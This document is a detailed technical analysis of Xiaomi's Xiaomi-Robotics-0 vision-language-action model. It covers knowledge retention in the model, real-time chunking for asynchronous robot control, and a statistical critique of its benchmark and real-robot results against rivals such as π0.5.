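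The row of zeros therefore shows that a VLM trained only on robot data stops giving usable answers in text, and that Xiaomi's mixture prevents this. Xiaomi interprets the zeros as severe forgetting of general knowledge, but the test can't show how much knowledge was lost.

### Why did the mixture work?

The success of Xiaomi's mixture is more surprising than the failure without it. *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B. Training on robot data alone reduced its POPE score from 88.87% to 0.04%, which independently confirms Xiaomi's score of zero. But the scores still fell steeply when the paper's training mixture contained equal parts robot data and general image and text data. Only one in seven samples in Xiaomi's mixture was general image and text data, yet its POPE score stayed at 88.5%.

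So a larger share of image and text data can't explain the difference. Xiaomi had more than 80 million such samples, many from robot cameras. It trained the VLM with the several-proposals method and froze it before flow matching began. Any of these choices could be responsible, as could ordinary training settings such as the learning rate. Xiaomi's experiment removed only the image and text data, so the results don't separate the other causes.

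Xiaomi also did not report how well the version trained without image and text data controls a robot, so it is unclear whether the retained skill improves movement. Evidence from other research is mixed. Yu and colleagues built a model with two copies of Qwen3-VL-4B, one frozen and one trained on robot data, and let the trained copy draw on the frozen one. Its average success rate on four simulated tasks was about nine percentage points higher than that of a model with one copy. This suggests that preserving the original knowledge helps, although the second copy also adds computing capacity. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on real robots, however, adding image and text pairs to the training data lowered success rates considerably. They suspect that understanding images and text competes with robot control for the same parameters.

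### Can the robot act on what the VLM has retained?

A robot has to use its knowledge to choose a movement, and a written test doesn't measure that. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in VLA models using a simulation. The robot arm faces two pictures, receives an instruction that describes one of them, and answers by placing a cube on a picture. The movement is deliberately easy. Every question appears twice, with the pictures swapped, so always choosing the left one scores 50%, the same as guessing.

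Xiaomi-Robotics-0 chose the right colour in 91% of cases and the right shape in 82%. It was clearly above chance for celebrities (68%), public information signs (64%) and emotions (63%). It did no better than guessing for telling the time (52%), the state of an object (50%) and counting (48%). Its average over all 12 categories was about 62%, the second-best result among the VLA models in the published scores, behind Microsoft's Magma with 72% and well ahead of π0 with 50%. Magma had also trained on image and text data alongside robot data.

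Ordinary VLMs did far better on the same material when they answered in text. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 98% on telling the time. Robot training doesn't account for the whole 46-point gap, because that model is twice the size of Xiaomi's VLM and a written answer is an easier format. But size and format alone probably don't explain a gap that large.

To find out where the knowledge goes, Kachaev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from the numbers inside each layer of the VLA models. In the middle layers of the VLM, the classifiers often did better than chance, even when the arm went to the wrong picture. The signal faded towards the layers that produce the movement, but comparatively little in Xiaomi-Robotics-0. There the classifiers' best accuracy was 68% in the VLM and 65% in the DiT, compared with 65% and 55% in π0.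 The handover through the KV cache therefore loses little. But much of what Qwen3-VL can say about a picture evidently never becomes available for choosing a movement, so a good score on a written test is only weak evidence that the model can use the same knowledge to act.

The scores on the ten written tests may also not hold for the finished robot models, because Xiaomi ran the tests after pre-training but before post-training, which uses only robot recordings. In the version for robots that pause while the model computes, Xiaomi unfreezes the VLM during post-training. The VLM trained without image and text data lost its ability to answer under these conditions, though post-training is shorter and starts from a better model. Xiaomi reports no written test scores for the models that took apart the Lego structures and folded the towels.

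It may be possible to recover a VLM's lost ability to answer questions about images after robot training. Aissi and colleagues compared the parameters of two VLA models with those of the VLM from which both had started, split the differences into many components, and learned how much of each to keep. For π0.5, this raised the score on a test of questions about images from 8.2 to 48.7, close to the original VLM's 53.8, while success on simulated robot tasks stayed about the same. Averaging the two sets of parameters had reduced robot success to zero. Both models they tested came from Physical Intelligence and were built on Google's PaliGemma. They did not test the method on a model built on Qwen3-VL.

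## How does the robot keep moving while the model computes?

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has an inference latency of 80 milliseconds, the time it takes to compute an action chunk, on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card. Xiaomi's test robot makes 30 movements per second, so the next two or three movements are due before the new chunk is ready. The robot can pause until then or continue with the old chunk, but continuing may make it jerk when it switches, because the model computed the two chunks from different images and they may not fit together.

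### Pauses and jerks

In synchronous execution, the robot carries out the first part of a chunk, captures new images and stands still until the model has computed the next chunk. If it replaces each chunk after ten movements, it moves for 333 ms and then stops for 80 ms, so pauses take up 19% of the time. Carrying out all 30 movements would reduce this to 7%, but the robot would act for one second on a single set of images.

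A robot that pauses twice a second can also end up in situations that the demonstrations never covered, because a person demonstrating towel folding does not stop like that. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, found signs of this on a two-armed robot controlled by π0.5. The robot completed tasks faster with their method for continuous movement than with pauses, even after they subtracted the time spent pausing.

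In asynchronous execution, the robot keeps carrying out its current chunk while the model computes the next one. The simplest version switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready. Black and colleagues show the danger of this with an example in which the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new chunk takes it under. Either route would work, but the new chunk arrives seven movements late, when the arm is already on its way over, so the arm has to change direction violently.

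Averaging the two chunks reduces the jump but steers the arm towards the obstacle, just as averaging the demonstrations steers a gripper into the cup. When the researchers added 100 ms of delay, averaging made the real robot oscillate strongly enough to trigger its protective stop. *FASTER* (2026) reports that simple switching also often failed in tests where a robot folded a towel and picked up a drink.

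### Real-time chunking

Black, Galliker and Levine proposed a method called real-time chunking in June 2025. It borrows from inpainting, which fills in a missing part of an image to match the rest. While the model computes a new chunk, the robot will carry out the next few movements of the old one. Real-time chunking keeps these movements, called the action prefix, fixed at the start of the new chunk and generates the rest to fit them.

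The original version needs no retraining. It changes the velocity at each flow-matching step:

v′ = v + g · (Y − Â)ᵀ diag(W) ∂Â/∂ã  with  Â = ã + (1 − τ)v

- ã and v are again the noisy chunk and the network's velocity.
- Â estimates the finished chunk by assuming that the velocity stays the same until τ = 1.
- Y contains the movements of the old chunk that the robot has not yet carried out.
- W holds a weight for each movement, which determines how closely the new chunk must match the old one there.
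- ∂Â/∂ã describes how the estimate changes when the noisy chunk changes.
- g is a factor that depends on τ. The researchers capped it because the method was unstable with few steps.

If the estimated chunk starts in the wrong place, the added term pulls it towards the frozen movements. The weights are 1 for these frozen movements and 0 for movements beyond the end of the old chunk. In between, they fall gradually because the old plan is still a useful guide but newer images may justify changing it. With a chunk of 16 movements, four of them frozen and the last five entirely new, the weights are 0.71 for the fifth movement, 0.19 for the eighth and 0.01 for the eleventh. Without these intermediate weights, a short frozen section pulls too weakly, and the new chunk may still switch to a different route.

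Black and colleagues tested the method for 28 hours of robot time on six tasks, including folding laundry, plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. They added delays of 100 and 200 ms to imitate a larger model or a distant computer. Real-time chunking lost no speed or accuracy, while the synchronous robot worked more slowly with each increase. However, the correction requires calculating ∂Â/∂ã, which takes an extra backward pass through the network at every step and raised the model's latency from 76 to 97 ms.

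Six months later, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, moved the work into training. They take a chunk from a demonstration, leave its first d movements clean and add noise only to the rest. The network learns to complete the chunk, and the loss counts only the part it has to generate:

L = Σ ‖ vᵢ − uᵢ ‖²  for all movements i ≥ d

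Here vᵢ is the network's velocity for movement i, and uᵢ is the correct velocity. The network also receives τ = 1 for each clean movement, which marks it as finished. Training draws d at random because the delay on a real robot varies. When the robot is working, the committed movements go into the network as input, and no correction is necessary.

In simulation, the new version did better than the original at delays of two or more movements and very slightly worse at shorter ones. On real robots building cardboard boxes and making espresso, the two performed about equally, but the new version cut the average delay, including the network connection, from 135 to 108 ms. It cannot gradually reduce the weight given to later movements in the old chunk, and its developers must choose in advance which delays to train for. Xiaomi adopted it two months after it appeared.

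### An 80-millisecond timeline

At 30 movements per second, each movement lasts 33.3 ms, so an 80 ms latency lasts as long as 2.4 movements. The robot can only switch chunks between movements, so the prefix has to cover three. The table shows what happens if the robot starts computing a new chunk after ten movements, a number chosen here for illustration. Each chunk has 30 movements, numbered from 0 to 29.

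| Time since the new images | The robot carries out | The model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | old movement 10 | starts computing, with old movements 10, 11 and 12 as the prefix |
| 33 ms | old movement 11 | is still computing |
| 67 ms | old movement 12 | finishes at 80 ms |
| 100 ms | new movement 3 | is idle |
| 133 ms | new movement 4 | is idle |
| 333 ms | new movement 10 | starts computing the following chunk |

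New movements 0, 1 and 2 correspond to old movements 10, 11 and 12, which the robot has already carried out by the time it switches. It therefore starts the new chunk at movement 3 and discards old movements 13 to 29. If it started at movement 0 instead, it would jump back by a tenth of a second and repeat those three movements.

The prefix can be longer than the latency requires, which leaves a margin for slow computations. Xiaomi trains with prefixes of zero to six movements. Six movements last 200 ms, which is also the longest delay that Physical Intelligence trained for in its box and espresso tests.

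A cheaper graphics card could use up that margin. *FASTER* measured a robot's reaction time with another VLA model, X-VLA, and the slowest reaction took 112 ms on an RTX 4090 and 329 ms on the weaker RTX 4060. If the latency of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 grew by the same factor, it would be about 236 ms. That rounds up to eight movements, two more than the longest prefix in training. The estimate is rough because reaction time includes more than computation, but Xiaomi's figure for a consumer graphics card applies to one of the fastest cards on sale. A laboratory with a slower one might have to retrain the model with longer prefixes.

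Asynchronous execution removes the pauses but does not by itself make the robot quick to react. Suppose a towel slips just after the cameras have captured the images. In the example above, the next images follow 333 ms later and affect the movements after another 100 ms, for a reaction time of 433 ms. A synchronous robot that replaces its chunk after ten movements would take 493 ms. To react much faster, the robot needs new chunks more often. Starting one every three movements would reduce the longest reaction time to 200 ms.

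### How the prefix can crowd out the cameras

At 30 movements per second, each movement is very similar to the last. If a gripper has moved to 10, 11 and 12 cm, the next positions are probably 13, 14 and 15 cm. A network that receives the first three numbers can predict the next few well without using the images. This keeps the training loss low in most demonstrations, but the predictions are wrong when the movement has to change, for example when the gripper should stop at 14 cm because the corner of the towel is there.

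Xiaomi calls this the temporal-correlation problem. Its synchronous model cannot use the same shortcut because it receives the robot's current joint positions but no movements from the previous chunk. The DiT's original attention pattern worsens the problem by letting even the last movement in the chunk attend directly to the prefix.

Xiaomi tested its remedies on towel folding, comparing them with a version of its model trained with the Physical Intelligence method alone. To flatten a towel, the robot grasps it and flings it. Sometimes it accidentally grasped several layers, so the fling could not open the towel and the robot needed to let go and grasp again. The version without the remedies often kept repeating the fling instead, while the version with them avoided such loops and folded more towels per minute.

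Xiaomi infers that the first version was copying the prefix instead of responding to the images. The comparison supports this, since the two versions differ in how Xiaomi trained them to use the prefix. But a prefix covers at most a fifth of a second, probably less than a whole fling. Pure copying would only continue the current motion, so to start the fling again, the model must still have been responding to something in the images or the joint positions. It more likely gave too little weight to the visual signs that the grasp was wrong. Xiaomi does not report how often the loops occurred or whether the synchronous version ever had them. A more direct test would keep the prefix the same, change the images and measure how much the new chunk changes.

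The shortcut may also do more harm in some tasks than in others. Black and colleagues found that their training-time version performed about as well as the original method in the espresso and box tests, although it used the same kind of prefix as Xiaomi's weaker version. Inattention to the cameras may matter more when the robot handles a towel with a hidden second layer than when it handles a cardboard box.

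### Xiaomi's four remedies

Each token in the DiT has a position number, which the attention step uses to calculate how far apart two tokens are. Xiaomi adds 10 to the position numbers of the noisy movement tokens. If the prefix tokens have positions 2, 3 and 4, the first noisy token has position 15 instead of 5. The gap helps the network distinguish movements that are already fixed from those it still has to generate, but it does not prevent the network from copying the fixed ones.

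Xiaomi uses a **Λ-shaped attention mask** to limit which tokens each token can attend to, or draw on. Each noisy movement token can attend to the images and the instruction (through the KV cache), the sink token, the joint positions and only the last few movements before it. Xiaomi calls the number of those movements w but does not give its value. The grid below uses w = 2, a prefix of three movements (P0 to P2) and five noisy movements (N3 to N7). An x means the token on the left can attend to the token above.

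```
      sink  joints  P0  P1  P2  N3  N4  N5  N6  N7
N3     x      x     .   x   x   x   .   .   .   .
N4     x      x     .   .   x   x   x   .   .   .
N5     x      x     .   .   .   x   x   x   .   .
N6     x      x     .   .   .   .   x   x   x   .
N7     x      x     .   .   .   .   .   x   x   x
```

The columns on the left and the diagonal band form the two strokes of the Greek letter Λ. N3 and N4 can attend to the prefix, so the new chunk joins the old one smoothly. Movements from N5 onwards cannot attend to the prefix directly, which Xiaomi says forces them to rely on other signals, such as the images.

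"Forces" is a little too strong, because the mask makes copying harder but doesn't rule it out. N5 can still get information from P1 and P2 indirectly, by attending to N3, which took in that information in the previous layer. With w = 2, information can travel two positions per layer, or 32 positions through the DiT's 16 layers, which is more than the length of the whole chunk.

During training, Xiaomi measures how far each chunk the model generates is from the demonstration, and gives examples with larger errors more weight in the loss. Copying earlier actions works well in most examples and fails in the few where the motion changes, so the weighting emphasizes those few. Suppose 95 of 100 examples have an error of 0.1 and the other five have an error of 1. If weight were proportional to error, the five difficult examples would account for about 34% of the total instead of 5%. Xiaomi does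 not publish the exact formula. The weighting may also emphasize operators' mistakes, since those are hard to predict too.

Xiaomi also hides some of the prefix at random during training but always leaves the last few movements visible. With a prefix of six movements, for example, training might hide the first, second and fourth. The last movements are enough for a smooth join, while the gaps make it harder for the model to continue a longer pattern. Xiaomi describes this method on its project page but not in the technical report, so it is unclear whether the model in the published tests was trained this way.

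Xiaomi compared using all of the remedies with using none, and did not test any of them separately. Either the mask or the error weighting might account for nearly all of the improvement. Anyone who wants to adapt the method therefore has to copy all of it or repeat the experiments.

Even with these remedies, the asynchronous robots were also less precise than the synchronous ones. In the Lego task, the two synchronous models sorted a slightly larger share of the bricks correctly than the asynchronous ones. Xiaomi attributes the difference to the asynchronous robots' slower reactions and less precise grip, which put some bricks under tension and made them shoot out of the workspace.

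### Later tests of prefix methods

*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared both versions of real-time chunking with two other methods, using the same code and base models. The comparison included the training-time method that Xiaomi's remedies build on, but not the remedies themselves. In Kinetix, a fast-moving two-dimensional simulation, the training-time method was robust even at delays longer than those it was trained on.

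The result was quite different in LIBERO, a simulation Xiaomi also used, where Agouzoul tested SmolVLA, a small VLA model that carried out all 50 movements of each chunk. When the model was trained for delays of up to eight movements, its success rate fell from about 60% without delay to about 25% at a delay of 20. The best method at long delays was A2C2, which uses a small extra network to correct every movement based on the latest images. It still succeeded about 58% of the time at a delay of 20.

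Xiaomi's delay of three movements is at the low end of that range, so the collapse at 20 has little bearing on its test robot. It matters more for anyone who wants to run the model on a remote server. Agouzoul cites an estimated delay of 273 ms for π0 on a distant server with a slow mobile connection. At Xiaomi's 30 movements per second, that delay would require a prefix of nine movements.

*Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to Xiaomi's mask, which cuts later movements off from the committed prefix. It extends the old chunk's influence beyond that prefix, restoring to the training-time method something like the gradual weights of the original method. Both choices make sense, because following the old plan makes the motion smoother and departing from it lets the robot react.

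*Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (September 2026) supports Xiaomi's general concern. It compares the movements a model generates when given a prefix to those the original model would generate from up-to-date images. Existing asynchronous methods reproduced only a fraction of the original range of movements, while a new training objective recovered nearly all of it. A robot with a narrower range has fewer ways to respond when a grasp goes wrong.

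*FluentAct* (2026) addresses a different weakness. Imitation trains the model on one continuation for each prefix, without comparing it with alternatives. FluentAct ranks several continuations by how abruptly they change the robot's commands at the switch, and trains the model to prefer the smoother ones. This should reduce jerks, but smoothness alone would not make a robot stop flinging a towel.

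*FlashVLA* (2026) also controls which movements can attend to which, though with a different mask from Xiaomi's. Removing only this restriction, a kind of test that Xiaomi left out, eliminated most of the method's benefit under delay. With the full method and a delay of one movement, average success on LIBERO was 97.8%, compared with 96.9% for a synchronous π0.5, and the time per movement fell from 53.8 to 22.1 ms. An attention mask can therefore make a large difference in asynchronous execution, but these results don't show that Xiaomi's mask does.

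### Doing without a prefix, or computing faster

*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, December 2025), from researchers at MIT, Nvidia and other institutions, gives the model the position the robot will be in when the new chunk takes over, instead of a prefix. In the timeline above, old movement 12 already specifies that position. The model would receive the current images and the joint positions from movement 12, and generate a chunk that starts there. A single position does not show how fast or in which direction the arm is moving, so it should give the model less to copy than a prefix of several movements.

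VLASH requires extra training too. Tang and colleagues found that VLA models make too little use of the joint positions, so they paired the same images with several later positions and the movements that followed each. The model then has to use the positions because the images alone no longer determine the correct movements. Xiaomi had the opposite problem, with a model that relied too much on the robot's own motion and too little on the images.

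With VLASH, a robot running π0.5 returned 11 of 20 table tennis serves from a person. It returned none with synchronous execution, simple switching or the original real-time chunking. The experiment didn't include the training-time version of real-time chunking, which avoids the original's extra computation, so it doesn't show that VLASH would beat the method Xiaomi uses.

A more obvious solution is to make the model compute faster. In *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reduced the latency of π0 with two cameras from 106.5 to 27.3 ms on an RTX 4090, without making the network smaller. They recorded the sequence of operations on the graphics card once and replayed it, which avoided the overhead of launching more than a thousand operations one by one. They also merged calculations and tuned how the card divides up the work. Frames of ordinary video are 33 ms apart,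 so the model can process every frame. In a demonstration, a gripper controlled by π0 caught a falling pen every time.

With three cameras, as on Xiaomi's robot, π0 took 36.8 ms, less than half of Xiaomi's 80 ms. The comparison is not quite fair because π0 is about 30% smaller, but it suggests that better engineering could shorten Xiaomi's latency considerably. If the latency fell to 33 ms or less, the prefix would only have to cover one movement, so there would be less to copy.

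A robot still needs asynchronous execution when its model computes faster, because even a short pause between chunks interrupts the motion. Factors other than computation can also limit a robot's speed. In a follow-up paper, *Realtime-VLA V2*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked on calibrating the robot, controlling its motors and learning what speed to use for each part of a task. Their robot worked about as fast as a person working casually, which was close to the physical limit of its lightweight arm.

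## How well does the model perform, and what do the tests prove?

Xiaomi tested Xiaomi-Robotics-0 in three simulations and on one real robot. The model had the highest average score in every simulation, and on the robot it folded more towels per minute than π0.5. Two outside teams have since tested it on tasks that Xiaomi did not choose, and it performed much worse.

### The tasks in LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv

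LIBERO has 40 tasks for one simulated robot arm, in four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the arm has to pick up a bowl that stands in a different place in each task. The Object suite changes the object instead, and the Goal suite keeps the scene but changes what the arm has to do. The Long suite has tasks with several steps, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and then closing the drawer. The score is the share of trials in which the arm completes the task.

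In CALVIN, a simulated arm works at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, lights and coloured blocks. The model receives a chain of five instructions, one at a time, and gets the next only if it has carried out the last. Its score is the average number of instructions it completes per chain, over 1,000 different chains. There are four versions of the desk, called A, B, C and D, and the test always takes place at D. The training data cover all four desks in the ABCD→D setting but exclude D in the harder ABC→D setting.

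SimplerEnv tests in simulation what a model has learned from recordings of real robots. One part simulates a Google robot that picks up a Coke can, moves one object near another, opens and closes drawers, and puts an apple in a drawer. This part's Visual Matching setting makes the scenes look as much like the real ones as possible, and its Variant Aggregation setting changes their appearance to test robustness. The other part simulates the WidowX, a small robot arm that puts a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate, one block on another, and an eggplant in a basket.

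All of these scores come from separate versions of the pre-trained model that Xiaomi trained further on each benchmark's demonstrations. This is standard practice, but it means the scores measure how well the model learns a known set of tasks from demonstrations of those tasks. They give little evidence of what it could do on a new robot without such training. Xiaomi also did not test a version that skipped pre-training, so the scores do not show how much the 200 million timesteps of robot data contributed.

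The simulations also do not test real-time control, the feature Xiaomi advertises most. A simulator normally pauses until the model has produced its next movements, so being slow does not lower a model's score.

### Which leads are larger than chance?

A robot that succeeds in 79% of a small number of trials might have succeeded in 73% or 85% of another set. NVIDIA, which makes its own robot benchmark, calculates that a success rate of about 90% is still uncertain by two percentage points either way after 1,030 trials. It adds that most published benchmarks use too few trials to tell two models apart.

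For two models with success rates p₁ and p₂ over n₁ and n₂ trials, chance alone will rarely produce a difference larger than

m = 2 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The table compares Xiaomi's score on each benchmark with that of the best rival in its technical report, and includes this margin. The rivals are EO-1 and FLOWER, two VLA models from 2025. CALVIN scores are numbers of instructions, so the margin there is calculated from the spread of chain lengths.

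| Test | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Best rival | Lead | Margin of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 98.7% | 98.2% (EO-1) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| CALVIN, ABC→D | 4.75 | 4.53 (FLOWER) | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| CALVIN, ABCD→D | 4.80 | 4.67 (FLOWER) | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, Visual Matching | 85.5% | 76.5% (EO-1) | 9.0 | 4 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, Variant Aggregation | 74.7% | 63.0% (EO-1) | 11.7 | 5 or less |
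| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 79.2% | 72.7% (EO-1) | 6.5 | 13 |

The WidowX lead is the least certain. Xiaomi does not state the number of trials, but its scores on the four tasks (95.8%, 62.5%, 75.0% and 83.3%) match 23, 15, 18 and 20 successes out of 24, or 96 trials in total. EO-1's scores do not fit 24 trials per task, but they fit 22 or 11. If EO-1 had 22 trials per task, the true difference between the models could be anywhere from a 6-point deficit for Xiaomi to a 19-point lead. With 11, the range would be wider. The different trial counts also suggest that Xiaomi took EO-1's scores from another team's tests instead of running that model itself.

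Xiaomi doesn't state the number of trials for LIBERO, either. It followed the OpenVLA team's procedure, which uses 50 trials per task, or 2,000 in all, and its scores are consistent with that number. If it ran 2,000 trials, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 failed 26 times and EO-1 about 36 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lead may be even smaller, because EO-1's four suite scores in Xiaomi's table average 98.4%, but the table gives their average as 98.2%.

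Gasgoo's statement that the model took the best results on every test is true of the averages but not of every individual task. EO-1 beat it on two of the four LIBERO suites, Spatial (99.7% against 98.8%) and Goal (99.2% against 98.8%), and stacked blocks more reliably on the WidowX. SpatialVLA put the eggplant in the basket every time, while Xiaomi's model did so in 83.3% of trials. Xiaomi's clearest advantage on LIBERO is in the Long suite, where it scored 97.2% against the best rival's 94.9%, but even that gap is just small enough to be due to chance in 500 trials.

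Xiaomi's lead on the Google robot is more convincing. The Visual Matching scores are consistent with 300, 240, 216 and 108 trials for the four tasks, far more than on the WidowX. About three-fifths of the lead comes from one task, placing the apple in the drawer, where Xiaomi's model succeeded in 75.0% of trials and EO-1 in 52.8%. The two models are nearly level on picking up the Coke can, at 98.7% and 98.0%. The table's margin for Variant Aggregation is based on the assumption of at least as many trials as under Visual Matching and on the least favourable success rates, and the lead is still more than twice that margin.

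The firmest result is on CALVIN, whose ABC→D test puts the model at a desk it has not seen before. Xiaomi's model reached an average chain length of 4.75. This is the sum of the shares of chains in which it completed at least one, two, three, four and five instructions (1.000 + 0.983 + 0.960 + 0.926 + 0.881). It completed all five in 88.1% of chains, compared with 77.8% for FLOWER. If every instruction were equally difficult, the success rates per instruction would be 97.5% and 95.1%, so Xiaomi's model would fail about half as often.

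The ABCD→D result is less secure than it looks. FLOWER's five shares in Xiaomi's table add up to 4.74, not the printed 4.67, so one of the numbers must be wrong. If the shares are correct, Xiaomi's lead shrinks to 0.07, about as large as chance alone could produce. On ABC→D, FLOWER's shares add up to 4.49 instead of the printed 4.53, which makes Xiaomi's lead slightly larger.

### What does a high LIBERO score leave out?

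LIBERO no longer separates good models. OpenVLA scored 76.5% in 2024, but seven of the 12 models in Xiaomi's table, including Xiaomi's own, score above 96%. The tests also use the same 40 tasks and simulated rooms as the training data, so a model could do well by memorising what to do in each room. Other researchers have built variants of the benchmark to investigate this, including *LIBERO-PRO*, which tests for memorisation, and *LIBERO-Plus*, which tests robustness to controlled changes.

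*LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on a different kind of LIBERO variant, in which the task was moved from the written instruction to the camera images. The instruction only told the model to follow the visual cue and complete the task. The cue could be a line of text, an arrow, a pointing hand, a sign, a series of pictures, a highlighted object, a machine-readable code or a faint preview of the object's path, and it stayed in view throughout the trial. The researchers built 1,347 cases from the 40 LIBERO tasks.

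Xiaomi's model completed 40.6% of the tasks, compared with 98.7% with ordinary instructions. It came fifth among seven models, behind Action-Sketcher (61.2%), InternVLA-A1.5 (56.8%), π0.5 (55.5%) and InstructVLA (50.9%). It did best with written text, at 51.5%, and worst with pictures of the task, at 30.3%. Ordinary LIBERO training doesn't include these kinds of instruction, so it would be unfair to call the lower score a failure at LIBERO. But the model performs the same movements almost perfectly when the instruction comes in its usual form, so what it has learned depends on that form.

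Qian and colleagues also gave the models ordinary written instructions while the cue in the image showed a different task. No model completed the task in the cue. Xiaomi's model followed the written instruction in 88.9% of trials, about ten points below its usual score, while π0.5 lost about two points. The unfamiliar marks in the image apparently disrupted Xiaomi's model more.

When the researchers left the instruction empty, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, completed the task shown by the cue in 59.8% of trials. This was the strangest result, because the model had barely detected the cues in a separate test with written questions and had completed no tasks when instructed to follow them. Most likely, it recognised the room and repeated what the demonstrations had shown there. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviour may reflect such shortcuts. Xiaomi's model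 completed 32.4% of tasks with an empty instruction, one of the two lowest rates, so it may rely on them less than OpenVLA-OFT. A test with neither cue nor instruction would have settled the matter, but the experiment did not include one.

A LIBERO score of 98.7% shows that the model can learn 40 tasks from demonstrations and repeat them in nearly identical conditions, but it is weak evidence that the model can follow instructions in general or handle a changed scene.

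### Lego bricks and towels on a real robot

For its tests on a real robot, Xiaomi compared four systems:

- Xiaomi-Robotics-0 with asynchronous execution and Xiaomi's own remedies against copying the action prefix
- the same model with asynchronous execution but without those remedies
- the same model with synchronous execution
- π0.5, also with synchronous execution.

Xiaomi trained π0.5 on the same demonstrations and with the same settings as its own model. It ran all of these tests itself.

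In the Lego task, the robot had to take a structure apart and sort the bricks by colour into bins. The two arms have to coordinate their pull, because a firmly attached brick will not come off if one gripper slips. Xiaomi built three different structures in each of three sizes, with 5, 10 and 20 bricks, and ran three trials with each structure. It also ran three trials with 34 bricks laid in front of the robot, some single and some joined in twos or threes. Each system was therefore tested on 417 bricks in 30 trials.

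Xiaomi measured the share of Lego bricks that ended up in the right bin and the throughput, the number of correctly sorted bricks per minute. It shows the results in a chart, and the text gives only the order of the systems, without figures. All four systems sorted a similar share of bricks correctly, with the two synchronous ones slightly ahead. Xiaomi's main version had the highest throughput, above the asynchronous version without the remedies. When both ran synchronously, Xiaomi's model was faster than π0.5.

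The asynchronous robots were faster but gripped less precisely, so they lost a few more bricks. Throughput counts only correctly sorted bricks, so the main version's advantage already accounts for those losses. A factory might prefer the faster robot if it can collect stray bricks later, but not if it must avoid losing any parts.

In the towel task, each system ran for two uninterrupted 30-minute periods with six different towels. Xiaomi counted any towel that took longer than two minutes as a failure. The main version folded 1.2 towels per minute and the other three systems each folded about 1, which comes to about 72 towels against 60 over the full hour.

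A handful of bad grasps could account for the 12-towel difference. Five attempts that each run to the two-minute limit take ten minutes, long enough for the faster robot to fold 12 towels. In the version without the remedies, some of the lost time did come from repeated flinging. Xiaomi does not report the number of failed attempts or separate results for the two half-hours. If both half-hours showed the same gap, the result would be fairly convincing, but with only two periods and no published spread, the 20% advantage remains uncertain.

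The comparison with π0.5 also mixes the quality of the model with the speed of the method used to run it. π0.5 had to pause while it computed, although Physical Intelligence had published methods that avoid this. Xiaomi's synchronous version, which also pauses, is a fairer comparison. It beat π0.5 on Lego throughput but only matched it on towels. That is a modest result for Xiaomi's pre-training, since Xiaomi's model trained on the 400 hours of towel folding during both pre-training and adaptation, while π0.5 trained on them only when Xiaomi adapted it. The gain on towels came from Xiaomi's method for running its model without pauses.

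Neither task shows how well the model works in unfamiliar situations. Xiaomi had recorded hundreds of hours of demonstrations of each task on its own robot, and it did not test the model in new rooms, with new kinds of objects or on new instructions. π0.5, by contrast, was tested in unfamiliar homes.

In April 2026 Xiaomi added a third task that needed far less data. After training on 20 hours of demonstrations, the robot put earbuds into their charging cases, which required telling left from right and fitting each into its own slot. Xiaomi reports on its project page that the robot completed three sets in a row without failure. This is encouraging because a small laboratory could collect 20 hours of demonstrations, but three sets are too few to establish how reliable the robot is. A robot that failed on half of all sets would still complete three in a row one time in eight.

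### RoboDojo: 60 tasks that Xiaomi did not choose

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) is the most thorough outside test so far, with 42 simulated tasks and 18 on real robots. The researchers come from universities including Hong Kong, Berkeley, Tsinghua and Peking. A non-profit foundation maintains the ranking, and companies may not fund or run the official evaluation. The team trained 30 models on the simulated tasks and tested most of them 150 times per task, across three training runs. They recorded complete successes and also gave points for partial progress.

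In the ranking of 3 July 2026, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 came sixth of 30 by points, with 6.93 out of 100, and fifth by success rate, with 4.18%. The leader, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, scored 13.07 points and succeeded in 8.80% of trials. Expert operators who steered the simulated robot succeeded in 76% of trials, so the tasks are hard but possible. The table shows success rates in the benchmark's five groups of tasks.

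| Group | What it tests | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | π0.5 | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | the same task in changed scenes | 5.6% | 8.2% | 87.8% |
| Precision | exact placement, such as tubes in narrow holes | 4.6% | 5.5% | 64.0% |
| Long-Horizon | many dependent steps | 6.9% | 14.7% | 74.3% |
| Memory | acting on something seen earlier | 3.7% | 4.6% | 74.3% |
| Open | instructions that were not in the training data | 0.2% | 1.7% | 79.8% |
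| Average | | 4.2% | 6.9% | 76.0% |

π0.5 did better in every group, which reverses the order in Xiaomi's own tests. The gap is largest in tasks with many steps. This is surprising in view of CALVIN, where long chains were Xiaomi's strongest point. But CALVIN divides the work into single instructions and tells the model when to start the next one. In RoboDojo the model has to keep track of its progress itself.

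Xiaomi-Robotics-0 does poorly on memory tasks because it receives the current images and joint positions but no earlier images. In one RoboDojo task, an object disappears on a conveyor belt and the robot later has to pick a matching one. By then, the model has no record of the first object.

For the Generalization tasks, Chen and colleagues ran half of the trials in standard scenes and half with different lighting, backgrounds and objects, plus up to 25 additional objects on the table. Xiaomi's model scored 13.81 points in the standard scenes and 1.05 in the changed ones, a drop of 92%. π0.5's score fell 72%, from 20.92 to 5.82. Nearly every model's score fell sharply, but Xiaomi's fell more than those of most other leading models.

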